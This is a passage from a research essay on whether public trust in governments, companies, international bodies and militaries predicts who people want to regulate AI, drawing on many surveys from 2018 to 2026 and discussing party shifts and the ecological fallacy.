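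An experiment on genetically modified food supports the view that people's attitudes to a technology shape whom they trust about it. Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, measured the attitudes of 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, then gave them information attributed to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. Neither the information nor its source had much effect on their attitudes, although information from a trusted source should have changed more minds if people relied on trust to judge the technology. Participants seemed to base their trust in the source on their existing attitudes to modified food.

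This is a serious challenge to Siegrist's model, but it does not settle the question for AI. Frewer and colleagues varied the source of a single set of materials, which is a much smaller change than years of good or bad experience with a company or a regulator. They also asked about trust in a source of information, and people may rely on a regulator for more than information. Finally, people who already have firm views on genetically modified food have little need to rely on anyone else's, but views on AI may be less firm, especially about dangers nobody has yet experienced.

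Almost two decades after proposing his model, Siegrist (2019), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed the research and concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group studied. Most of the studies were surveys, which he said provide limited information about causes. He called for more experiments on whether trust influences attitudes to a technology or results from them.

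This uncertainty matters less for whom people want to govern AI than for how much regulation they want. Risk beliefs can hide or exaggerate the effect of trust on the choice of regulator only if they are related to that choice, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference between government and firms varied relatively little with perceived risk. The correlation of −0.37 between company trust and perceived risk also limits the distortion. If answers followed a bell curve, about 62% of people with below-average trust in technology firms would see above-average risk, compared with 38% of those with above-average trust. So even if the preference for government were 4 points stronger among people who saw more risk than among those who saw less, this would create a gap of only about 1 point between the two trust groups.

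Adjusting for risk would therefore probably remove little of any real link between trust and choice of regulator, unless particular worries mattered more than the general question could show. In the Eurobarometer, fear of having nobody to complain to was associated with less support for self-regulation, and fear of unclear responsibility with more. A single rating of AI as a risk or an opportunity would combine these fears, and their effects could cancel out.

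## The case that politics and nationality shape both trust and preference

Trust in government and support for state-led governance could correlate even if neither affects the other. An American on the left may trust federal regulators and also want them to control AI companies because both opinions follow from an older belief about what governments are for. A German may hold both opinions because German regulators have handled other industries fairly well. Trust would then predict preference across a sample of mixed parties and countries, but much less among people who share both.

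Beliefs about risk could confound the link in the same way, but it is hard to tell whether people fear AI because they distrust its makers or the reverse. This is less of a problem for party and nationality, because trust in AI policy does not determine people's nationality, and most people lean towards a party long before they think about who should regulate AI. Researchers who adjust for party and nationality are therefore less likely to remove part of the effect of trust.

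### Trust in four regulators

In early 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the European Union (EU), the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 3,605 Americans and 28,333 adults elsewhere. The survey measured trust but did not ask who should regulate AI. It also asked whether AI made people more concerned or more excited, which gives a rough idea of their risk beliefs.

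The table shows the percentage of people with some or a lot of trust in each regulator in nine of the countries, and the median across all 25.

| Country | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 56 | 37 | 24 |
| South Korea | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| Poland | 53 | 44 | 37 | 13 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
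| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Median of 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

Trust clearly varies by nationality. The share of people who trusted their own country to regulate AI ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, a far wider gap than any between parties or age groups in American polls. But people in some countries also trust regulators more in general. Nigerians trusted the EU slightly more than Germans did, and Germans were the most trusting of the nine EU publics surveyed. Comparing trust in different regulators within one country avoids this problem. Greeks were 16 percentage points more likely to trust the EU than their own country, while Poles were 9 points more likely to trust their own.

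Even the ranking of countries depends on the survey. dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*, an account of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index Report, says that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in that comparison. In the Pew survey, five countries scored lower than the United States.

### Ideology and opinion of the regulator

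Within countries, people on the left and right differ over which regulator they trust. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% of those on the left. Poushter and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in 14 other countries. For the EU, the gap is reversed in some countries. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 61% of those on the right.

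Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe also trusted the EU less on AI. The gap was widest in Germany, where 43% of people with a favourable view of Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of those with an unfavourable view. It was narrowest for the Party for Freedom in the Netherlands, at 60% compared with 72%. Supporters of most of the same parties trusted the United States more than other people did, so they are not simply distrustful, and their politics seems to affect how much they trust the EU relative to the United States.

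Trust in a regulator to handle AI varies even more with people's general opinion of that regulator. In Poland, 61% of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, the equivalent figures were 57% and 12% for the United States, and 55% and 21% for China. This supports the claim that older loyalties shape trust, though a favourable opinion of the EU probably already includes some trust in it, so the two questions partly measure the same thing.

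Trust varied with attitudes toward AI as well as with politics. In 19 of the countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the excited group had this trust, compared with 16% of the concerned group.

### A change of president as a test

Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were usually more willing than others to trust their country to regulate AI. In a single survey, this could mean that people who trust the state vote for whoever runs it. Comparing surveys from before and after a change of government is a better test, because the governing party and the opposition trade roles.

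In May 2024, under President Biden, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. By September 2025, under President Trump, the figures were 9% for Democrats and 26% for Republicans. Bell (2025) notes in *Public Trust in Government* that since the 1970s, trust has been consistently higher among members of the president's party.

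Republicans have also replaced Democrats as the party more confident in the government on AI. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) repeated, in *Americans and AI 2026*, the two confidence questions that Pew had asked in August 2024. The national share lacking confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose only from 62% to 67%, but it fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats. Opinion of companies also divided along party lines. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher two years later.

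If trust in government drives support for state-led governance, Republicans should have become more willing to let the federal government regulate AI after January 2025, and Democrats less willing. In February 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 3,610 registered voters about several proposals for regulating AI, after they had read arguments for and against each one. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a repeat of the survey with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. The table shows the answers alongside those on trust.

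| Question | Dates compared | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Trust the government in Washington | May 2024, September 2025 | 11% to 26% | 35% to 9% |
| Lack confidence in government to regulate AI | August 2024, February 2026 | 70% to 61% | 54% to 74% |
| Lack confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | August 2024, February 2026 | 60% to 53% | 59% to 65% |
| Support government tests before use | February 2024, summer 2025 | 76% to 84% | 88% to 81% |
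| Support government audits | February 2024, summer 2025 | 74% to 82% | 82% to 78% |
| Support disclosure of training data to government | February 2024, summer 2025 | 67% to 77% | 81% to 76% |
| Support a ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | February 2024, summer 2025 | 83% to 83% | 86% to 78% |
| Support labels on deepfakes | February 2024, summer 2025 | 83% to 83% | 85% to 81% |

The tests, audits and disclosure rules covered AI programs that make important decisions about people in areas such as health care and hiring. Support for all three moved in the direction that trust predicts, rising 8 to 10 points among Republicans and falling 4 to 7 points among Democrats. These changes cancelled out in the national totals, where support for government tests fell only from 81% to 79%.

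Support for government tests moved less than trust did. Republicans gained 15 points relative to Democrats in support for the tests and 29 points in confidence in the government to regulate AI. Democrats also remained strongly in favour of the tests, although most had little confidence in the government.

Republicans' support changed only for the proposals that gave officials power to examine AI programs, not for the two rules about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). This pattern is consistent with trust mattering most when officials must use their judgement. But Democrats' support for banning deepfakes in campaign advertisements fell by as much as their support for tests, so the pattern does not hold for both parties.

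### What else could explain the shift

Changes in concern about AI do not explain these results. Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that between 2023 and June 2025, the share who were more concerned than excited fell by 9 points among Republicans, to 50%, and rose by 5 points among Democrats, to 51%. If concern had driven support for government tests, Republican support should have fallen.

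Loyalty to a party's policy explains these preferences no better. The White House published an AI Action Plan opposing government regulation just before the 2025 survey began, yet Republican support for regulation had risen since 2024.

Relative trust explains the change in support for government tests among Democrats but not among Republicans. In 2024, slightly more Democrats lacked confidence in companies than in the government. By 2026, distrust of the government was 9 points higher than distrust of companies, and Democrats' support for tests had fallen. Among Republicans, distrust of the government exceeded distrust of companies by 10 points in 2024 and by 8 in 2026, yet support for tests rose by 8 points. Confidence in the government, taken alone, predicts the Republican change better.

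The two Maryland surveys are not perfectly comparable. The first covered registered voters and the second all adults, and the samples came from different online panels. If each party made up about two-fifths of each sample, random error alone would rarely produce a change of 7 or 8 points, but a difference in recruitment might. Some people also changed party between the surveys, so the group identifying as Republican in 2025 was not exactly the same as in 2024.

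### Judging the government's record

A different question gives the opposite result. McClain and colleagues found that in August 2024, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried that AI regulation would be too weak. In early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little. Democrats had lost trust in the government but were, if anything, more likely to want it to do more.

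The wording explains much of this. People who say the government has done too little are judging its record, so a Democrat who dislikes the Trump administration's approach to AI has an obvious reason to say so. Among Republicans, 39% said the amount of regulation was about right, compared with 14% of Democrats. Willingness to give officials new powers is closer to a preference for state-led governance, and on that measure Democrats moved the other way.

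Polls taken after January 2025 mostly show that the parties differ little in their demand for regulation. In the Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes an April 2025 survey in which 58% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, without the partisan disagreement the pollsters had expected. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* reports that 72% of likely voters in each party supported mandatory safety tests before release.

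The preference for government over companies also looks stable. *The AI Safety Majority*, by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found in 2026 that voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In the July 2023 poll that offered government regulation or self-regulation, the figures were 57% and 18%. The questions were worded differently, but the margin was nearly the same under both presidents.

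People who lose trust in the president can turn to other parts of government rather than to companies. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to regulate AI, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Industry was the most popular single choice, but more than twice as many voters chose some part of government. A Democrat could therefore lose trust in the White House and still favour government regulation, which may be one reason the overall preference has changed so little.

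Partisan differences are clearer in views on working with other countries. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively. In a May 2026 poll described in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. On this issue, party is associated with both trust and preference, as the shared-cause account predicts.

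### Why countries are poor guides to individuals

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) compares countries on whether people think AI needs regulation, who they expect to regulate it, and how confident they are in various organisations to develop and use it. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports a sample of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries.

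An earlier study in the series, published in 2023, covered 17 countries and appears to be the source of the October 2022 figures in Dreksler and colleagues' review. Since 64% of people accepted regulation by industry and only 34% had high confidence in technology companies to regulate AI, at least 30% accepted industry regulation without that confidence. Some may have been thinking of other industries that use AI, such as banks or hospitals, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people can accept a regulator they do not especially trust.

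Even a strong correlation between countries' confidence in government and their support for government regulation would not show that individuals who trust government support regulation more than those who don't. The table gives an invented example with 100 people in each of two countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who trust the government | 80 | 30 |
| Of these, want it to regulate AI | 60 (75%) | 12 (40%) |
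| People who distrust the government | 20 | 70 |
| Of these, want it to regulate AI | 18 (90%) | 42 (60%) |
| Everyone who wants it to regulate AI | 78 | 54 |

Country A has more trust in government than Country B and more support for government regulation. Yet within each country, people who distrust the government are more likely than those who trust it to want it to regulate AI, by 15 points in A and 20 in B. A long history of competent regulation in A could have raised both trust and support across its whole population. Social scientists call inferring individual patterns from group averages the ecological fallacy.

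In the 2025 Maryland survey, state results are a misleading guide to the views of each party's supporters. Support for government tests was lower in the most Republican states (74%) than in the most Democratic ones (85%), yet it was higher among Republicans (84%) than among Democrats (81%). The same reversal occurs for audits, disclosure and both rules on deepfakes. Independents may partly explain it. National support was 79%, below the figure for either party, so independents must have been less favourable, and they may be more numerous or more sceptical in Republican states.

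Patterns across countries sometimes match patterns among individuals. In the Pew data, people tended to have less trust in their country to regulate AI where a larger share of the population was mainly concerned about it (a correlation of about −0.5). Concerned individuals were also less trusting in most countries, but Poushter and colleagues needed individual answers to establish this.

Countries also differ in too many ways for a few dozen national averages to isolate the effect of trust. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that people in emerging economies reported more training in and knowledge of AI than people in advanced ones, which could affect both their confidence and their choice of regulator. Where two surveys cover the same countries, the link between trust and preference looks weak. Indians were far more likely than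 Germans or Britons to trust their own country in the Pew survey, but in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, only Germans and Britons of the three clearly preferred government rules to those made by firms.

### Trust within a party or a country

Supporters of the other accounts can reply that trust may still matter among people who share a party and a country. Pitlik and Kouba found a small link between relative trust and support for state intervention that remained after they adjusted for country and ideology. Among Americans, Bullock and colleagues found links between trust and support for slowing AI that remained after they adjusted for political orientation. By contrast, Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for both country and ideology and found no clear link between trust and demand for regulation. But ideology did not clearly predict that demand in their data either, which makes it harder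 to claim that politics shapes preferences.

The size of the party differences also limits how much party could explain. Suppose the two parties are equally large and that, within each party, confidence in the government is unrelated to wanting more regulation. In 2024, people with confidence in the government would have been slightly more Democratic than those without it. Since more Democrats worried that regulation would be too weak, people with confidence in the government would have been about 1.5 points more likely to worry about this. On the 2026 figures, people with this confidence are more often Republican, so they would be about 4 points less likely to say the government has done too little.

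These gaps are too small to explain a large difference between trusting and distrustful people. But because they point in opposite directions, a weak link between trust in government and demand for regulation could change sign when the presidency passes to the other party, even if people's reasons for wanting regulation stayed the same. The AIMS survey took place in 2023, under a Democratic president, and Lundgren and Tallberg's in late 2025, under a Republican one.

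Nationality may also change how trust affects preference, rather than create a false link between them. This could explain why Czeglédi found that trust in government went with more support for intervention in some countries and less in others. Trust may lead people to welcome regulation where their government promises it, and to accept its absence where their government says none is needed. If so, averaging surveys taken under different governments in the same country could hide real effects of trust, just as averaging across countries can.

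## Whether trust in international bodies and militaries becomes support for them

Most research on trust and AI governance compares governments with companies, although people often trust other institutions more than either. In 2018, Americans had about as much confidence in their military to develop AI as in university researchers, and machine learning researchers trusted international bodies such as CERN far more than the US government. If people want AI governed by the institution they trust most, many should choose an international organisation or the armed forces. Polls do not always offer those options. In the Fox News poll that Balara describes, the reported answers were the technology industry, the states, Congress and the president.

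### The RAND survey's international option

Sargent and colleagues did include an international option when they asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while the US government and private firms had moderate support.

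More than a fifth of respondents must have chosen "none of the above", because it ranked above the more popular partnership, which had over a quarter of the other answers. The majority for partnerships is therefore a majority of at most four-fifths of respondents.

The label "multinational partnership" is also ambiguous. Sargent and colleagues meant cooperation between governments, such as a shared licensing system or a joint laboratory, but a respondent could easily have pictured a group of multinational companies. Sargent and colleagues even write of "AI managed by multinationals" when describing older Americans' views.

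To find out who chose each answer, the researchers used multinomial logistic regression, a method for outcomes with several unordered options. It estimates how the odds of choosing each option over a baseline, here "none of the above", vary with each predictor. The predictors were how important people considered monitoring AI and US leadership in AI, how concerned they were about Chinese leadership, and their sex, generation and income.

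Each extra point on the scale for the importance of monitoring goes with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". The coefficient is 0.208 on a logarithmic scale, which gives an odds ratio of *e* to the power of 0.208, or 1.23. If people who rated monitoring at 5 were equally likely to give either answer, otherwise similar people who rated it at 10 would be nearly three times as likely to choose the partnership as "none of the above".

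The table converts the published coefficients for all three attitudes into odds ratios for one extra point.

| Answer, compared with "none of the above" | Importance of monitoring AI | Importance of US leadership | Concern about Chinese leadership |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multinational partnership | 1.23 | 1.18 | 0.96 (not significant) |
| Public-private partnership | 1.02 (not significant) | 1.28 | 1.04 (not significant) |
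| US government | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Private firms | 0.91 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Foreign government | 0.69 | 1.27 | 1.12 (not significant) |
| No oversight necessary | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.00 (not significant) |

Because all the ratios share a baseline, dividing one by another compares two answers. With each extra point on monitoring, the odds of choosing the US government over private firms rise by about 23%, while the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over the US government rise by about 10%. Concern for oversight was therefore more strongly associated with preferring the US government to companies than with preferring international to national control.

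Concern about Chinese leadership in AI had similar coefficients for the US government (0.135) and private firms (0.108), so it barely predicts whether people prefer the state or companies. It mainly distinguishes people who chose American institutions from those who chose other answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), a companion report on the same survey, found that people who knew more about AI were no more or less worried about China leading in it. The worry probably reflects how people see China in general, which fits the account that politics and nationality shape preferences.

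People who placed more importance on US leadership had higher odds of choosing each answer, even a foreign government. Wanting America to lead seems unlikely to make anyone trust a foreign government with AI. Sargent and colleagues reasonably infer that people who cared about US leadership were simply more likely to have a view on who should run AI.

Two of their other conclusions are less secure. They say that attitudes mattered more than demographic characteristics, but the odds of choosing a multinational partnership were 2.4 times as high among people in households earning $50,000 to $99,999 as among those in the poorest households, a gap as large as that associated with a difference of about four points on monitoring. They also say that the link between monitoring and multinational governance held even among people who saw AI as a national competition. But the published regression doesn't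 let this link vary with concern about China, so it assumes the link is the same for everyone and cannot test that assumption.

The survey is least useful for testing whether trust predicts preference, because the same answer measures both and the regression includes no separate rating of trust in any institution. The regression also doesn't include beliefs about risk, since the importance of monitoring is closer to demand for regulation than to such beliefs.

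### Scientific bodies and treaties

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults. Respondents said who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI and, in a separate question, whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety.

The Future of Life Institute's own summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), shows that international institutions ranked high both as decision-makers and as sources of safety guidance. As decision-makers, international scientific organisations only narrowly beat national government agencies. About half of adults favoured either international or independent scientific organisations. For guidance on safety, people most trusted university researchers and international bodies, though one in five trusted nobody.

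Differences between groups give some support to the idea that people want decisions made by the institutions they trust. The pollsters tested how much respondents knew about what AI can already do. The least knowledgeable 15% trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as academic and non-profit researchers, and ranked technology companies first as decision-makers. The most knowledgeable 24% trusted university researchers and ranked international scientific organisations first.

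But trust and preference diverged among the 17% of adults who wanted AI as capable as human experts to be developed through normal business processes or as fast as possible. They thought technology companies should determine its development, but they trusted university researchers and technology journalists for guidance on safety. These answers are compatible, since people can want a group's advice without wanting it to be in charge. The published results do not link the two answers for individual respondents, so they don't show how many people gave both.

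Support for a specific treaty is easier to interpret, because respondents are told what the international body would do. In its 2025 survey, the University of Maryland asked whether the United States should work to create a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce the ban. After reading arguments on both sides, including the objection that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who used the weapons anyway, 74% were in favour. Support was 75% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats.

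Trust in international regulators is much more partisan. Far more Democrats than Republicans trust the EU to regulate AI effectively. If that trust extended to other international bodies and determined support for them, the treaty should have divided the parties too. The comparison is rough because the United States would help write the treaty but has no say in EU law. The data on trust and support also come from separate surveys, and the Maryland researchers did not report how much respondents trusted the proposed agency.

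Republicans may accept an international agency for weapons while rejecting international control of AI in general. In May 2026, most Republicans wanted the United States to regulate AI independently of other countries. The AI Policy Institute found in a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters that Democrats supported international coordination more than Republicans did, while Republicans were more supportive of measures presented in terms of security. The largest Republican lead, 11 points, was on export controls. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, too, the preference for international rules was strongest for warfare.

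Gallup found that 79% of Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. With 74% in favour of the weapons treaty, many people probably want both the treaty and a national lead in AI. Support for the treaty had fallen 7 points from 81% in 2024, while support for domestic government testing of AI programs fell by only 2 points.

### Limits on military use

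In early 2026, a dispute between the US military and the AI company Anthropic led pollsters to ask who should decide how the armed forces use AI. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded broader access to its Claude models, but the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued.

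Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters conducted from 8 to 12 March. The table shows the answers that both reports break down by party.

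| Position | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees | February | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | February | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| The government should use emergency laws to make AI companies comply | February | 35% | 28% | 54% |
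| Sides with Anthropic in the dispute | March | 47% | 78% | 14% |
| Sides with Hegseth and the Department of War | March | 31% | 4% | 62% |

In February, 29% wanted companies to give the military full access. In March, 42% said a company should have the right to decide how the military uses its technology, 23% wanted the company and the military to compromise, and 17% said the military should be able to use any important US technology whether or not the company agreed.

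The party gap depended heavily on the question. It was 15 points when Morning Consult asked whether companies should be allowed to set restrictions, and 64 points when Change Research asked people to choose between Anthropic and Hegseth. Events between the two polls or differences in their samples may explain some of this, but naming a member of Trump's cabinet probably led people to answer based on their view of the administration rather than of military AI. Answers about Hegseth are therefore a poor measure of what people think of the armed forces.

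Military families also sided with Anthropic over the Pentagon, by 44% to 35%, a smaller lead than among voters overall. Change Research's published results do not show whether these families trusted the military more than other people did.

In the February survey, people's answers about trust did not match their preferences on military access. When asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 14% of respondents chose the military and 14% chose AI companies. An independent scientific or ethics review board came first with 22%, and 25% were not sure. If people simply backed the institution they trusted more, they should have split evenly, but they favoured company restrictions by 53% to 29%.

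ITIF does not report how trust and preference were related among individuals, but its totals imply that at least 39% of the sample wanted AI companies to set restrictions without naming them as their most trusted institution. That is nearly three-quarters of those who wanted companies to set restrictions. Many of them may still have trusted companies more than the military, because the question recorded only their first choice.

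People may have supported the companies because they wanted the restrictions. The survey gave surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples of what companies could forbid, and both were unpopular: 21% supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, and 54% thought AI-powered mass surveillance was too dangerous and violated privacy and civil liberties. Neither poll described a company that wanted fewer limits than the military did, so we can't tell from them whether people supported the limits or supported companies setting them.

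Both polls also presented the decision mainly as one for the company or the military. Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (2026) reports that the law professor Alan Rozenshtein agreed that nobody would want an aircraft maker to decide which missions the Pentagon flies, but argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI. Respondents in the March poll who chose "something else" often called for Congress to set the rules too. Someone who greatly respects the armed forces could agree, since civilian control of the military is a long-standing American principle. That person could trust the military to build or use AI without supporting military governance of it.

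The 2026 polls show that the military's high rating in 2018 is a poor guide to whom Americans want to set limits on its use of AI. But they cannot establish that people who trust the military reject military control, because the public's view of the military may have changed since 2018, and the earlier question was about developing AI, not overruling a supplier.

### Final say in safety disputes

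A few months later, the public favoured the government over AI companies in a different kind of dispute. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 US adults who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about AI safety. Of these, 49% chose the government, 15% chose companies, and 35% were not sure.

People may favour whichever side would restrict AI, which would help reconcile these answers with the earlier polls. Anthropic wanted limits that the Pentagon rejected, whereas in a dispute about safety, most respondents probably pictured a regulator restricting a company. Trust in the companies' motives is a less likely explanation for their support in the earlier dispute, because only 9% of the June sample thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were primarily designed to protect the public. However, people may also trust the military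 differently from a safety regulator, even though both are part of government.

Verasight also asked respondents whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a new model was safe. The two were then in dispute over the model's safety. Thirty percent trusted the government more and 14% trusted Anthropic more, but 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. At least 19% of the sample, or about two in five of those who wanted the government to have the final say, therefore chose it without having said that they trusted it more in this case.

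Age groups that trusted the government more relative to Anthropic also tended to prefer it more strongly over companies for the final say. Adults under 30 trusted the government over Anthropic by 21 points and preferred it over companies by 39. Among those aged 30 to 49, the leads were 9 points for trust and 28 for preference. The other two age groups fit the pattern closely, but four group averages are very little evidence about individuals.

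The pattern disappears when comparing Republicans with Democrats. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Republicans were the most likely to trust the government over Anthropic, by 38% to 9%. Yet 52% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats wanted the government to have the final say. The survey is one of the most relevant to the relative-trust account because it asked the same people about trust and preference, but the published tables do not show how preferences varied with trust.

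### State-run development and public ownership

Under a stronger form of state-led governance, the government would develop advanced AI or own the companies that do. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI, according to an article in Lawfare. A year later, the Trump administration compared its AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. *Americans and AI* reports that, as part of the mission, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons was seeking AI tools to speed up weapons development.

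Polls on public ownership come closest to measuring support for such a project, but the results vary enormously with the proposal.

| Proposal | Date | In favour |
|---|---|---:|
| The federal government takes a significant ownership stake in a private company | August 2025 | 23% |
| The federal government's stake in the chipmaker Intel | August 2025 | 43% |
| Government stakes in companies that matter to national security and receive taxpayer support | August 2025 | 62% |
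| AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, as Senator Bernie Sanders proposed | June 2026 | 64% |
| The same transfer, attributed only to "a Senator" | June 2026 | 69% |

The first two figures come from one survey of voters by Napolitan News Service (2025), so the difference cannot reflect a change in opinion or a different sample. Almost twice as many voters supported the Intel stake as thought such stakes appropriate in general. The 62%, reported by The Washington Times (2025), comes from a question that gave two reasons for government ownership. The last two figures are from Verasight, which gave respondents no "unsure" option and so probably recorded some weak opinions as support.

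Verasight randomly assigned respondents one of two versions of its question. Naming Sanders, a democratic socialist, lowered support by 5 points overall and by 11 points among Republicans, from 59% to 48%. The proposed fund was the same in both versions, so the difference suggests that some Republicans judged the policy partly by who was proposing it.

Support for the fund is weak evidence of support for state control of AI. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big* (2026) explains that Sanders presented the fund as a way for the public to share the returns on research and infrastructure it had paid for. A person could want a share of the profits and still want the companies' managers to make every technical decision. The Next Web also points out that redistribution tends to poll better as a general idea than as a detailed proposal.

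CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) gave respondents short arguments for and against each of 79 economic policies. After reading the arguments, people supported policies on ownership and governance significantly less than job retraining and other labour-market measures. Most policies still had more supporters than opponents.

In a September 2026 poll of Democratic voters, far more supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it (Phillips, 2026, *Popularist Public Ownership*). The question covered operation as well as ownership, which makes it much closer to state-led development. Phillips commissioned the poll and argues for nationalisation, and the sample leaves out Republicans and independents, so the result is weak evidence of opinion across the whole country.

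None of these ownership results is paired with a measure of trust in the government to run AI, but the party figures suggest that trust in the current government is not the main reason for support. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that by February 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Four months later, 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans supported the stock transfer when Verasight did not name Sanders. Democrats may trust public ownership as an institution while distrusting the president who would oversee it, or they may care more about redistributing wealth.

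## Why the studies disagree and what could show cause

Some researchers have found that trust predicts people's views on governing AI, but others have found no link. The table shows that they often tried to predict different things. The last column gives standardised coefficients.

| Study | Survey year and place | Trust measure | Outcome | Risk held constant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
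| Zhang and Dafoe | 2018, US | Confidence in institutions to develop or manage AI | Support for developing AI | No | No link, but the regression probably left out the trust ratings |
| Wilczek and colleagues | 2019, ten European countries | None | Government or industry regulation | Worries were the predictors | Choice varied with the type of worry |
| Bullock and colleagues | 2023, US | Trust in government and AI companies | Slowing AI | Yes | Government +0.16, companies −0.14 |
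| Bullock and colleagues | 2023, US | Same | Banning some advanced AI | Yes | Government +0.12, companies unclear |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 2025, seven countries | General confidence in government and technology companies | Agreement that AI requires regulation | Yes | No clear link with either |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | 2025, seven countries | Same | Choice of government or firms as regulator | No | Each kind of trust went with more support for that regulator |
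| Sargent and colleagues | 2025, US | Same question as the outcome | Whom people would trust most to manage and operate AI | No | Cannot separate trust from preference |
| Verasight | 2026, US | Government or Anthropic, on one model's safety | Final say in safety disputes | No | Trust and preference matched by age group but not by party |
| Pitlik and Kouba | Several years, 37 countries | Confidence in the state minus confidence in companies | Larger economic role for the state | No | +0.09 |
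| Czeglédi | Several years, 113 countries | Confidence in government and companies | Larger economic role for the state | No | Companies −0.04 to −0.08, government about zero |

### Which results really conflict

Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government did not predict whether people wanted AI regulated, but people who trusted government more were more likely to prefer it to firms as the regulator. Both can be true because people who agree that AI needs rules can still choose who should write them based on trust. The question about regulation did not specify a regulator, and the same survey later described self-regulation by technology firms as one way to regulate AI. Someone who wanted companies to write all the rules could therefore agree that "AI requires regulation". In the AIMS survey, by contrast, two of the three questions about slowing AI mentioned government.

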